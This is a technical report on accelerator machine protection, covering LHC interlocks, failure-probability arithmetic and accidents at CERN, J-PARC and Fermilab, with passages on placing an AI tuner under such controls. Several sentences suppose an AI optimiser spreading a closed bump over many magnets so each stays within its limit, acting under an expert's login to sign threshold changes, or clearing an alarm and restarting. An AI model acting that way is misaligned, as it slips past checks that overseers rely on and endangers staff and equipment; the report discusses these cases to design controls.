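Ten turns take 0.89 ms (Schmidt's text has 89 microseconds, which is one turn). The field has then fallen by a fraction

ΔB/B₀ = 1 − e^(−0.00089/2.53) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

The magnets normally bend the beam by 2.41 milliradians, so the angle is now wrong by Δα ≈ 0.85 microradians. The resulting shift elsewhere in the ring is

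Δx = √(β₁β₂) ÷ (2 sin πQ) × Δα.

Here β₁ and β₂ describe the focusing at the magnet and at the point of observation, and the beam's width at each place is proportional to the square root of β. Q is the number of sideways oscillations a proton makes per turn. With β₁ = 4,000 m and β₂ = 100 m, the beam has moved by 0.32 mm, or 1.4 beam widths, where one width is one standard deviation of the beam's profile.

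The time constant τ does not match the other figures in the calculation. In such a circuit, τ should equal the inductance divided by the resistance, and Schmidt's values of 1.7 henries and 0.78 ohms give 2.18 seconds. With that value the beam would move about 0.38 mm, or 1.7 widths, which slightly strengthens the case for fast protection.

A shift of this size matters because the nearest collimators are only about six beam widths from the centre of the beam. Schmidt considers a 500 MJ Gaussian beam that suddenly moves by 1.7 widths. A collimator at six widths would receive less than 0.1 MJ. At five widths it would receive 2.2 MJ, and at four widths 35 MJ, enough to make it explode.

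Real LHC beams have more protons in their outer parts than a Gaussian distribution would. Allowing for this, Lindstrom and colleagues estimate that a shift of one beam width could have put 1 MJ into the collimators with the settings they expected for the 2022–2026 run. In Schmidt's simulation, a D1 trip moves the beam roughly that far in 0.7 ms. After 10 ms, the beam would have moved 14 widths and destroyed the collimation system.

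Schmidt rates such a trip as likely during the life of the LHC. CERN therefore designed the protection to detect the fault and remove the beam in less than 1 ms, and built a monitor that can detect a change of about one part in 10,000 in the magnet current. The monitor takes 20 microseconds and the dump takes 278, for a total of about 0.3 ms, which leaves some margin even against the 0.7 ms estimate.

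The LHC upgrade will replace the D1 magnets with superconducting ones, whose current decays far more slowly after a power failure. However, it will also introduce a faster hazard. The new focusing magnets near the experiments need a device that spreads a quench through the coil so that the stored energy does not overheat one spot. If this device fires by mistake while beam is circulating, the losses could exceed 1 MJ within five turns, or 450 microseconds, according to CERN's *PDSU to CLIQ DQHDS interlocking via BIS concentrator*. CERN's solution includes a direct connection from the device to the interlock controllers. Lindstrom and colleagues also propose changing the device's circuit to weaken its effect on the beam.

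### Failures too fast for electronics

Some failures, such as a misfiring injection magnet, happen too fast for an interlock to respond. Sakharov puts the cutoff for the LHC at about three turns of the beam around the ring. Kicker magnets are the main source of such failures because they change the beam's direction in a single pass.

The injection kickers reach full strength in less than a microsecond. If they fail to fire, the incoming protons miss their orbit and hit an absorber. If they fire at the wrong time, they deflect protons already circulating, which hit an absorber on the opposite side. The absorbers sit a quarter of a sideways oscillation after the kickers, where the displacement is largest. The main injection absorber is almost 6 m long and has movable jaws. It gives no protection if the jaws are too far open, so it depends partly on the electronic interlock system, which checks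 their position before allowing injection.

A dump kicker can also fail by firing spontaneously, out of step with the abort gap, which sweeps part of the beam across the machine. Wenninger calls this asynchronous dump the "ultimate unavoidable failure" and gives an estimate of about one spontaneous firing a year. None had yet occurred with a high-intensity beam, though the kickers had been running below their full voltage. *Injection and Dumping Systems* (2017) warns that without dedicated absorbers the swept beam would cause massive damage to magnets near the dump and in the neighbouring arcs.

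One fixed absorber protects the extraction magnets, and a movable one about 9 m long protects the first superconducting magnet beyond them. With the upgraded beams, that magnet's coils could still receive around 20 joules per cubic centimetre, a level the designers considered acceptable. Sakharov says magnet damage becomes possible at roughly 1 joule per cubic centimetre. He cautions that such limits vary with the type of loss, but the difference leaves some doubt about how much margin the absorber provides.

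Collimators provide more general passive protection. In 2018 the closest ones were 5.9 beam widths from the beam's center and the narrowest magnets near the experiments were at 10.4, so a beam drifting off course would normally hit a collimator first. But a collimator cannot withstand the full beam. Schmidt cites calculations in which the LHC beam tunnels about 30 m into a solid target, because the first bunches thin out the material so later ones travel deeper. The collimators can absorb the first losses while the interlock system removes the rest of the beam.

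These failures limit what an AI tuner can safely control. An interlock can stop the effects of a bad setting on a slow magnet, but a bad kicker strength or firing time causes damage in one pass, so those settings have to be checked before the beam moves. CERN already does this for transfers between rings, where the interlock system allows extraction only if the magnet currents along the route are within their limits.

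### The layers of protection

An accelerator has several layers of protection, and the faster ones generally use less information. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Large Research Instruments* (Schmidt, 2015) gives typical speeds for the two interlock layers. The table starts with the layer closest to the beam.

| Layer | Speed | Complexity | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbers and collimators | No reaction time | Solid blocks, some with movable jaws | Particles whose path crosses them, whatever the cause |
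| Hardware interlocks | Nanoseconds to microseconds for dedicated electronics, milliseconds for industrial controllers | Simple logic with yes-or-no inputs | Conditions that have a sensor and a threshold |
| Software interlocks | About a second | Programs that combine readings from many systems | Slow drifts and suspicious combinations of readings |
| Control-system limits | Before a command takes effect | Permitted ranges and sequences within the control software | Bad requests, but not faults that follow a good one |
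| Operators | Seconds or longer | Human judgement | Unfamiliar patterns, if the displays reveal them |

In one of Schmidt's examples of layered protection, an operator means to change a beam angle by 0.001 milliradians but types 0.01. A control-system limit can reject the command if 0.01 is outside the permitted range. If it is within the range, the beam moves, and a software interlock may detect that the orbit has left its normal region. If the beam moves too quickly for the software interlock, protons hit a collimator, the loss monitors respond, and the hardware removes the beam.

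The upper layers add useful protection, though they do not replace the hardware below them. A software interlock can often detect a problem seconds before it affects the beam, and rejecting a command loses no beam time. Schmidt reported in 2015 that CERN's software interlocks had run for six years without an unsafe failure. When they detect a fault, they either block injection or send a dump request to the hardware.

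A command filter belongs with the control-system limits, while a learned constraint is closer to the operator's judgement.

### Detecting one fault in several ways

Engineers guard against common-cause failures with diverse redundancy, in which different kinds of equipment detect the same fault. For example, the magnet current monitor can detect a D1 trip before the beam has moved noticeably. If that monitor fails, the beam loss monitors respond when the edge of the beam reaches a collimator. The planned monitor of total beam current would respond once enough protons had been lost. A damaged cable or a wrong threshold in one of these systems should leave the other two working.

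The number of independent chances to catch a fault depends on the fault. When dust falls into the beam, for example, the magnet current monitor does not help. All three also send their requests through the same interlock system to the same dump. For this shared path, CERN relies on duplicate channels. In the present system, one circuit board in each controller handles both channels. The new version gives each channel its own board, so one fault is less likely to disable both. A separate trigger board can also request a dump if the main link to the dump system fails.

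An incident at the LHC in March 2011 shows why this matters for automatic tuning. A beam position monitor began to report a large, false displacement, and the orbit feedback, a program that keeps the beam centred, changed the steering magnets in response. The reading stayed wrong, so the feedback kept adjusting the magnets until the beam was lost. Schmidt shows two snapshots taken 7 seconds apart, between which the magnet settings grew steadily more extreme.

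The feedback worked as designed. The steering magnet settings would have revealed the mistake, though more readings from the same monitor would not have, and Schmidt suggests a software interlock that checks those settings. An AI tuner that relies on a faulty sensor could make the same error.

### Reaching a safe state

Every interlock needs a safe state, a condition the experiment can reach quickly and in which it does no further harm. For the LHC beam, the safe state is an empty ring. Some machines can reach a safe state more easily than others.

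In a linear accelerator, the interlock only has to stop the source or deflect the beam near the start, because the particles already on their way carry little energy. But it has to act quickly, because one millisecond of uncontrolled loss at the European Spallation Source could deposit 130 kilojoules. In pulsed machines, a magnet can also fail between two pulses and misdirect the whole of the next one, so the interlock has to check the magnets before it allows that pulse.

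A storage ring also has to get rid of the beam already inside. In some electron rings, operators can do this by switching off the accelerating field. Electrons lose energy as light whenever they go round a bend, so without the field they drift gradually into the walls all around the ring. Schmidt reports that this was enough for PETRA, a ring in Hamburg, and at first for LEP, the electron collider that previously occupied the LHC's tunnel. CERN had to add kickers and absorbers when it raised LEP's energy and intensity, which shows that an upgrade can take away a machine's safe state. Protons in the LHC lose very little energy as light, and only the dump block can survive the full beam.

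Dumping the beam does not remove the energy stored in the magnets. After a quench, a separate system has to switch resistors into the circuit and heat the coil to spread the energy out. An optimiser that controlled magnet currents as well as the beam would need protection for both, and each has its own safe state and time limit.

The dump must be available whenever beam is circulating. The kickers must push harder as the protons gain energy, so dumping a 7 TeV beam with the settings for 450 GeV would send it in the wrong direction. A monitoring system continually compares the kicker voltages and magnet currents with the values required at the beam's present energy. If they begin to drift from those values, the system requests a dump while the beam can still leave the ring correctly.

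## Reliability, testing and permission to change a limit

Interlocks rarely have to act, so a stuck relay or dead sensor may go unnoticed until the next demand, a moment when the machine needs its protection system to prevent harm. Engineers therefore decide how reliable each interlock must be, estimate whether it is that reliable, and test it often enough to keep it so. They also restrict who can change its limits, because a working interlock may still act too late if its limit is wrong.

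### Grading the hazards

CERN graded the LHC's hazards by how often each would occur and how much harm it would do without protection. Schmidt gives the resulting matrix, in which each number is a protection integrity level. The higher the level, the more the designers must do to show that the protection is robust.

| Expected frequency | Minor: under 2 days' repair or 100,000 Swiss francs | Severe: 2–20 days or up to 1 million | Major: 20–200 days or up to 50 million | Catastrophic: over 200 days or 50 million |
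|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least once in 100 days | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Probable: once in 100–1,000 days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Occasional: once in 1,000–10,000 days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remote: not expected in 10,000 days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A magnet power supply failure that deflects the full beam is probable and has major or catastrophic consequences, so it rates 3 or 4. Losing a low-intensity test beam on its first turn around an empty ring does little harm and rates 1.

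Some grades depend on a guess about how often an accident will happen. Wire scanners measure the beam's profile by moving a thin wire through it, and an intense beam can melt the wire. Schmidt grades this accident as occasional and minor, which gives level 1, but elsewhere in the same lecture says the probability of an operator causing it is high. If it were graded as frequent, the level would be 2. An automated tuner that ran the scans itself could also move the hazard into a higher frequency category.

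*Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (Todd and Kwiatkowski, 2016) explains how such grades become requirements for particular devices. Engineers accept a risk at level 1, so a level 4 risk must be lowered by three levels, and several protective functions can share that reduction. In one example, three functions must together lower the risk of an orbit feedback failure from level 3 to level 1. One of them, which extracts energy from the magnet circuits, is also the only protection against a level 4 risk, a quench that starts when a magnet coil shifts slightly as its field rises. That function must therefore lower the quench risk by three levels on its own.

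CERN adapted this scheme from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines four safety integrity levels. For a function with no more than one demand a year, each level sets a range for the average probability of failure on demand. The range for level 1 is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter, so the range for level 4 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For functions with more frequent demands, the standard limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures instead.

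The LHC did not have to follow the standard. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* describes the next edition as mainly covering systems whose failure could harm people or the environment, although engineers may also use it for equipment. Todd and Kwiatkowski note that no law required the LHC's machine protection. The LHC's legal safety system controls access to the tunnel. If somebody enters while beam is circulating, that system drives solid stoppers into the beam's path, even though the beam would then damage the machine. It also requests a beam dump so that machine protection can remove the beam before the stoppers reach its path.

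### The probability of failure on demand

Suppose an interlock has a single channel, meaning one sensor, one decision circuit and one output. Let λ be its rate of dangerous failures, those that leave it unable to trip without giving any sign. If the channel was working at its last test, the probability that it has failed by time t is

p(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt, as long as λt is small.

A test at time T reveals any failure, staff repair it, and the probability drops back to zero. A demand can come at any moment between tests, so the relevant figure is the average over the interval:

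average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

If an interlock has one dangerous failure per hundred years and is tested once a year, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or one demand in 200. With a daily test, the probability is one in 73,000.

Adding a second channel makes protection more reliable if either channel can stop the machine, because both must then fail before protection is lost. If each channel has a dangerous failure rate λ and is tested at interval T, the probability that both have failed is (λt)² at time t after a test, with an average of λ²T²/3. However, either channel can also cause a false trip. If both channels have to agree before the machine stops, false trips become rare, but one dangerous failure disables the protection. Engineers often compromise by using three channels and stopping the machine when any two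 agree.

The table below compares these arrangements, assuming that each channel also produces a false alarm once every ten years and that the alarm lasts a day before someone repairs the channel.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Tested yearly | Tested daily | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| Two, either can trip | λ²T²/3 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2 |
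| Two, both must agree | λT | 10⁻² | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three, any two can trip | λ²T² | 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The smallest numbers in the table are unrealistic because they assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of dangerous failures are common-cause failures that disable every channel at once. For two channels tested yearly, either of which can trip, this adds

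0.05 × λT/2 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴,

more than seven times the figure for independent failures. A third identical channel would barely help, since the same event would disable it too. More frequent tests would help, and so would a different kind of sensor. Schmidt attributes most failures in electronics to power supplies, cables, mechanical parts and connectors, several of which two channels can easily share.

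The formulas also leave out systematic failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) defines these as failures with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures can remove. Examples include a wrong threshold and a software bug. Systematic failures have no random failure rate λ to put into the formulas, and a test finds them only if it recreates the conditions that trigger them. The errors of a trained neural network with fixed weights are systematic in this sense, because the network gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input.

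### Tests that withhold the beam permit

The LHC's beam loss monitors require tests every 24 hours. Dehning describes a counter in the control electronics that tracks the time. If the tests are overdue, the electronics withhold the beam permit. They do not dump a beam that is already circulating, but once that beam is gone, nobody can inject another until the monitors pass the tests.

In one test, the control unit commands each circuit board in turn to withdraw its permit signal and checks that the signal disappears. It also sends the boards different values for the beam energy and checks that they switch to the right thresholds. Another test varies the high voltage on each ionisation chamber, which induces a small current in the detector and tests every step from the detector to the decision.

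This daily test cannot show whether radiation still ionises the gas. Technicians check that with a radioactive source every few years. CERN accepts the long interval because even a leaking chamber still works. In general, though, the part of a system that a frequent test misses can dominate the result. If a daily test finds 99% of the dangerous failures in the single channel above, and the other 1% wait three years for a fuller test, the average becomes

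0.99 × 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × (0.01 × 3)/2 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The untested 1% accounts for more than 90% of this total.

Every dump also tests the dump system. Wenninger explains that software then checks the recorded signals to confirm that the system acted correctly and kept all its redundancy. Without the redundancy check, a duplicated system with one failed channel would still appear to work normally, even though it no longer had a backup. If either check fails, operation stops until an expert has examined the equipment. If both pass, CERN treats the dump system as good as new, and t in the formula returns to zero.

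### The cost of false trips

In 2012, operators ended about a third of the LHC's high-intensity runs, and the protection system ended the rest. Most of these automatic beam dumps were responses to real problems elsewhere in the machine, but Wenninger attributes about 14% of all dumps to faults in the protection system. Nearly two-thirds of the dumps caused by such faults came from the quench protection, where radiation disturbed the electronics. The beam loss monitors caused 13% and the beam interlock system 1.5%.

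An estimate of λ covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. Before the LHC started, a working group predicted the rate of false dumps. The observed rate roughly matched the prediction, but the largest cause turned out to be the effect of radiation on electronics, which the group had not included.

Electrical noise in a single monitor can also cause a false trip. About 4,000 monitors each produce 25,000 readings a second in their shortest time window, or nearly 9 trillion a day in total. If one reading in a trillion crossed its threshold by chance, the LHC would lose about nine beams a day. Dehning's group therefore searched weeks of recordings for the largest noise peaks and compared them with the thresholds.

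Dehning lists design choices by what they improve. Making a device fail safe increases protection but not uptime, because each internal fault then stops the machine. Redundancy and voting can improve both. Engineers at CERN calculated the probabilities of damage and false alarms together, and used the results to choose the hardware and decide how often to test it.

### Masks and safe beams

Some interlocks hinder operators while they are setting up an accelerator. For example, a collimator may not be in its final position yet, so its interlock would block every attempt to inject beam. CERN lets operators mask certain interlock inputs, but only when the beam is too weak to do damage. Operators could instead widen the limits temporarily, but somebody might forget to restore them or restore them wrongly.

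To find out how weak that is, CERN fired 450 GeV protons into a stack of metal plates and found that copper began to suffer damage at about 2 × 10¹² protons. It first set the limit for a safe beam at half that number. It later lowered the limit to 5 × 10¹¹ because the real beams were narrower than expected, which concentrated their energy. At higher beam energies each proton carries more energy and the beam shrinks further. Simulations gave the rule

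safe number of protons ∝ E^(−1.7),

where E is the beam energy. By this rule the limit at 7 TeV is about 5 × 10⁹ protons, a hundredth of the number at injection. In terms of stored energy, it falls from about 36 kilojoules to 5. Even a safe beam can quench a magnet.

Redundant instruments measure the beam's intensity and energy. A dedicated system uses their readings to signal to the interlock controllers whether the beam is below the limit. When it isn't, the controllers ignore every mask, so a mask that an operator forgot to remove has no effect during high-intensity running.

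This rule proved too strict for some of the work, because the beam position monitors needed normal bunches of about 10¹¹ protons to give reliable readings. CERN therefore added a relaxed limit that permits two or three normal bunches at top energy. Protection experts can select it during commissioning. At 4 TeV, the beam energy in 2012, the copper damage level extrapolated by the same rule would be about 5 × 10¹⁰ protons. Two or three bunches exceed that by a factor of roughly four to seven. Under the relaxed limit, protection depends on the interlocks that operators cannot mask and on the experts' judgement about each test.

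Similarly, operators may inject only a weak test bunch, of at most 10¹¹ protons, into an empty ring. The interlocks allow a more intense batch only while beam is already circulating, because a circulating beam is good evidence that the magnets are set correctly.

### Who can change a threshold

CERN controls threshold changes more tightly than masks because a mask is temporary, while a new threshold stays in force at full intensity. A panel with one representative from each main protection system decides on changes to the beam loss thresholds. Experts enter each change in software that compares it with the previous values and checks its size, and two people must sign it electronically.

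Schmidt's rule is that nobody should be able to change the most critical parameters remotely, but where changes are necessary, the laboratory should control and log them and let only authorised staff make them. The LHC uses this exception for its loss monitors, because engineers send thresholds over the network from a central database to the electronics. According to Wenninger, when an authorised expert changes a critical setting, the software attaches a digital signature to it, and the receiving computer rejects any setting without a valid signature.

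An AI agent with ordinary write access to the control system could not produce such a signature, but one running under an expert's login might, which is a good reason to require a second person.

Every 24 hours, the system also compares the settings in the electronics with those in the reference database, and it withholds the permit if they differ or if the comparison is overdue. This detects corrupted memory and unauthorised edits, but not a threshold that is wrong in the database itself, such as one based on mistaken assumptions about where protons would be lost.

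### Raising the intensity in steps

CERN sets up the whole LHC cycle, from injection to collisions, with no more than three normal bunches, less than a thousandth of the full design beam. At that intensity, operators widen the beam until it touches the collimators and check that the losses appear where they should. They also let protons drift into the abort gap, then trigger a dump to imitate an asynchronous dump on a small scale.

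The LHC's first increase in beam intensity, in 2010, was slow. After an initial period with weak beams, CERN reviewed the protection system and then raised the stored energy to between 1 and 2 MJ, about the most that any earlier accelerator had handled. It planned to stay there for four weeks. Outside experts reviewed the system before the energy went above 10 MJ. In 2011 the LHC passed 100 MJ after 11 steps over about nine weeks. In 2012 it needed seven steps and two weeks, because experience with the machine had made most of the waiting unnecessary.

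Before physicists can try unusual magnet or collimator settings on the accelerator with a beam above the safe-beam limit, they must write a detailed description of the changes and the procedure. Wenninger reports that writing it often reveals steps that could not have worked, and that the requirement encourages people to use a weaker beam.

Together these rules give operators less freedom as the stored energy grows. Operators can mask interlocks and try unusual settings with a weak beam, but they need a review to do either with a strong one, and any increase in intensity requires evidence from the previous step. A laboratory could treat an AI tuner the same way, letting it search widely with a safe beam and narrowing its range as the intensity rises. The tuner's results would need checking at each step, because settings found with a weak beam may not suit a strong one, and Wenninger warns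 that the instruments can also give different readings at the two intensities.

### Approval from outside the laboratory

At U.S. Department of Energy laboratories, some changes also need the department's approval. Its order *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version, requires a laboratory to define a safety envelope for each accelerator. The envelope consists of operating bounds, procedures and essential controls such as interlocks and barriers. The department must approve the envelope and every change to it. Many small machines are exempt, including those of 10 MeV or less.

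The order also requires laboratory staff to assess any new activity, including a temporary change, that could introduce unreviewed hazards. If the envelope does not adequately cover the hazard, or if staff expect to exceed its bounds, they need the department's approval before they start. If they violate the envelope, they must stop at once and put the equipment in a safe and stable condition. If the department orders a shutdown because of a violation, one of its managers must approve the restart.

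The order has no rules specific to AI. It protects workers, the public and the environment, so a threshold that protects only a magnet may fall outside it. A laboratory could probably introduce an AI tuner without the department's approval if the existing controls covered everything the tuner could do. It could not let the tuner go beyond the approved bounds, even for a short trial.

### Standards for AI in a safety function

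The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists AI among the changes to the scope of the third edition. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition sorts AI software into three classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. Developers can build and review class I software entirely with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*). According to BSI, the draft applies to class I, and to class II only together with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.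 Its only provision for class III is that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A simple statistical model might qualify for class I or II, but a language model that writes control code would probably belong in class III.

TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will cover AI inside a safety function, AI used to design or verify such a function, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. An interlock around an AI tuner is an example of the last.

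ISO/IEC warns that continued learning undermines the evidence from testing, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. An optimiser that updates its model after every measurement keeps learning by design.

The 2024 report also grades AI by how close it is to the safety function, from level A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions inside that function, to level D, where it is outside the function and separated enough that it cannot affect it. Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Their AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the forecast. An AI tuner would count as level D only if it had the same separation and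 could not change thresholds or masks.

Even this design could have a common-cause failure, because the AI and the shutdown system read the same hydrogen sensors. The designers added a check on the sensor data, but it protects the forecast, not the shutdown.

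## What accelerator accidents show about failed protection

The LHC's loss of beam in March 2011 is the closest published precedent for an optimiser that relies on a bad sensor. A faulty position monitor gave false readings to the orbit feedback, which contained no AI. In other accidents, staff had masked the detectors, the interlock was too slow, or the designers had not foreseen the hazard.

### A controller with a stuck sensor

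*Putting it into Practice* (2016) describes the LHC's orbit feedback, which reads 1,056 beam position monitors and calculates new strengths for more than 1,060 small steering magnets. The LHC was the first proton collider to need such automatic corrections for safe and reliable operation. Jones reports that readings arrive 25 times a second, but the loop has a bandwidth of only 0.1 Hz, so it takes a second or two to remove most of an error.

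A simplified model shows how one bad monitor can cause a loss. Let x be the beam's true displacement at the monitor and m the reading. The feedback moves the beam against the reading:

dx/dt = −km, with k ≈ 2π × 0.1 ≈ 0.6 per second.

If the monitor works, m = x and the displacement shrinks to zero. If it reads too high by a fixed amount e, then m = x + e and the beam settles at x = −e, which is wrong but stable. But if the monitor is stuck at a value c, moving the beam does not change the reading. A beam that starts at the centre then follows

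x(t) = −kct,

and keeps moving for as long as the feedback runs. Schmidt gives the example of a monitor stuck at 1 mm. In this model it would move the beam by 0.6 mm a second, or about 4 mm in the 7 seconds between his two snapshots of the 2011 event. The real feedback weighs all the monitors together, so a single one should have less influence.

The feedback displaced the beam with a closed bump, in which some steering magnets push the beam aside and others bring it back. The orbit in the rest of the ring barely changes, so monitors there read normally. A bump also weakens the collimators' protection, because the beam can touch the wall inside the bump while still well centred at the collimators.

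CERN had expected this kind of fault. *Machine protection & Closed Orbit* (Wenninger, 2005) lists minimising wrong steering caused by faulty monitors as one aim of the feedback's design. Steinhagen (2007) planned to test the monitors' electronics before each run, compare readings using a weak beam, and look for spikes, steps and signs of failure while the feedback was running. Any checks in place by 2011 did not prevent the loss.

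Schmidt's proposed check on the steering magnets should work because a real orbit error should rarely need such strong corrections in one place. Beam loss monitors provide another defence because they do not use the position readings. A drift lasting seconds also leaves plenty of time to dump the beam, which takes less than a millisecond. Schmidt records that the beam was lost, but does not say whether the dump system removed it or whether CERN changed the feedback afterwards.

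An optimiser misled by the same monitor could lose the beam faster than the feedback did, because it can take large steps. It might also spread the bump over many magnets so that each stayed within its limit.

### A power supply that stopped responding

A feedback loop can also fail in the equipment that carries out its commands, as happened on 23 May 2013 at J-PARC, a proton accelerator complex in Tokai, Japan. In its hadron hall, physicists fire protons at a gold target to produce other particles. The accelerator ring normally releases 3 × 10¹³ protons over 2 seconds, and a feedback system adjusts a focusing magnet to keep the flow even.

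Koseki and Naito (2014), in *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC*, trace the accident to a circuit board with an unstable supply voltage. For the first 0.3 seconds of the beam release, the magnet's power supply did not respond properly to feedback commands. It then recovered, its current jumped to 159 amperes, and 2 × 10¹³ protons hit the gold target in 5 milliseconds. They arrived at about 270 times the normal average rate, close to the laboratory's own figure of 250 times, and partly melted the target.

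Three protective measures at J-PARC were too weak. The system gave only a warning when the current deviated from the requested value. A shutdown would have taken more than 6 milliseconds, longer than the pulse. The current limit was the power supply's maximum of 340 amperes, although 120 was enough for routine work. J-PARC afterwards made such a deviation stop the beam, cut the shutdown time to below 1 millisecond and lowered the limit to 120 amperes. The lower limit would have prevented a jump to 159 amperes even if nothing had detected the fault. Tomizawa, Okamura and Nakagawa call the short pulse "unanticipated" in *Accident of J-PARC Slow Extraction Operation*.

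Neither the target's container nor the room around it was airtight, so radioactive material reached the hall where people were working. *Present Status of J-PARC* (Koseki and Hasegawa, 2014) reports that 102 people entered the controlled area that day and 34 of them received doses of 0.1 to 1.7 millisieverts, all below the legal limit. Medical examinations found no ill effects. KEK's *Accident at J-PARC Hadron Experimental Facility* (2013) had earlier given a provisional count of 30 exposed people, because some of those present had not yet been measured.

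An alarm stopped the experiment. According to The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013), the researcher in charge decided there was no danger and restarted it 13 minutes later. Physics Today's *Japanese physics lab ignores radiation leak* (2013), which summarises another newspaper's report, adds that the experiment stopped several more times that day as radiation rose, and that somebody switched on a ventilator at 15:15. KEK's announcement confirms that exhaust fans carried radioactive particles outside but does not mention the restart, so the evidence for the restart comes only from press reports.

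J-PARC did not notify the regulator until about 33 hours after the accident. A neighbouring laboratory that shared the accelerators kept running its beam experiments for another three hours, according to the news report *Tests continued for 37 hours after radiation leak at neighboring lab*.

According to *Recovery from the great earthquake in 2011 and a radioactive material leak* (Bessho, 2022), J-PARC responded by building an airtight target chamber, sealing the beamline room and the hall better, and installing monitors for radioactivity in the gas around the target. It also introduced an "alert status" for signs that are neither a minor fault with a known cause nor an obvious emergency. During an alert, the facility manager gathers the relevant staff to analyse the situation. The hadron hall reopened to users in April 2015, almost two years after the accident.

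An AI agent with permission to clear an alarm and restart could repeat the researcher's mistake, so a laboratory should control that permission as strictly as it controls masks.

### Masked detectors and slow sampling at the Tevatron

The Tevatron was a superconducting collider at Fermilab that stored protons and antiprotons. Its CDF experiment used Roman pots, movable vessels that bring particle detectors close to the beam. On 5 December 2003, near the end of a run, one of the pots moved back into the beam after operators had sent it a command to retract.

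Mokhov, Czarapata and colleagues (2006), in *Beam-Induced Damage to the Tevatron Components*, found that the pot's brakes could not engage while its motor was receiving drive pulses, even if a limit switch had been pressed. The vacuum was also pulling on the pot with 700 pounds of force, and no physical stop kept it away from the beam. The pot came to rest 5 mm from the centre of the pipe.

Particles from the pot then quenched nearby magnets. As the field decayed, the beam moved sideways by about 0.005 mm per turn. In simulations, it first touched a collimator about 300 turns, or 6 milliseconds, after the quench began. The whole beam then struck the collimators over about 8 milliseconds. It cut a groove in a 5 mm thick tungsten collimator and damaged a steel one. The quench spread to magnets served by 16 of the ring's 24 refrigeration buildings, and repairs took ten days.

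Two systems might have dumped the beam in time. The quench protection took only 60 samples a second, and the loss began just after one of them. The beam loss monitors were fast enough to help, but Fermilab had masked all of them during collisions. Its engineers built them in 1983 for experiments in which a false trip wasted a few minutes. Once the machine became a collider, a false trip could waste antiprotons that had taken a long time to accumulate, so Fermilab decided to run without the monitors. CERN's later rule, under which masks have no effect when the beam is intense, would have prevented this.

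Fermilab added a fast detection system that takes 5,000 samples a second and requests a dump within 2 milliseconds of a quench, well before the beam would reach the collimator in a similar accident. It also fitted hard stops to the pots and designed new loss monitors with separate thresholds for injection, acceleration and collisions. After one power glitch, staff found and corrected a fault that let the masks come back in an arbitrary state, when the design required them all to be off.

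### An interlock that caused the fault

On 25 October 2004, CERN was testing the extraction of an intense beam from the Super Proton Synchrotron. A septum magnet made the final bend out of the ring, deflecting the outgoing beam without disturbing the circulating one. Goddard (2006) explains in *Transfer Line Damage During High Intensity Proton Beam Extraction from the SPS* that the beam induced electrical noise in the cables of the magnet's temperature sensors. The magnet's controller treated the noise as overheating and cut the current, so the beam left at the wrong angle.

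The beam contained 3.2 × 10¹³ protons at 450 GeV, with a total energy of about 2.3 MJ. It hit the vacuum chamber of a magnet downstream, making a 25 cm cut through the wall and a groove about 110 cm long on the inside. Drops of steel condensed on the opposite wall. Schmidt gives the length of the groove as 70 cm, but in Goddard's account that is the distance from the start of the chamber to the cut.

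Staff already knew that the temperature alarms were false. Goddard writes that staff had masked the alarms in software, but Wenninger (2004), in *TT40 incident at 23:46 on 25th October 2004*, says that an expert had disconnected the sensors. Both say that the trips continued because the noise also reached other interlock signals.

The controller's logic was wrong too. It should have blocked the extraction first and cut the magnet's current afterwards. A separate system did check the current, but too early. Goddard reconstructs the sequence:

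| Time before extraction | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 ms | The power supply trips |
| 7 ms | The check finds the current 0.5% low, which is within tolerance |
| 3 ms | The logged current is about 2.5% low |
| 0 ms | The current is about 6% low and the beam leaves |

Engineers knew about this blind period and were working on a solution. A simple estimate made it look unimportant. The blind period lasted about 10 milliseconds in a cycle of 28.8 seconds, so a fault at a random time had a probability of

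0.01 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

of falling within it. But the faults were not random, because the intense beam caused them and they clustered near the moment of extraction. Wenninger estimates that they fell within a window of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, which raises the probability to between 1% and 10%.

An automated tuner could produce the same kind of correlation. If the unusual settings it tries also disturb the sensors or power supplies, failure rates measured during routine operation will underestimate the risk during tuning.

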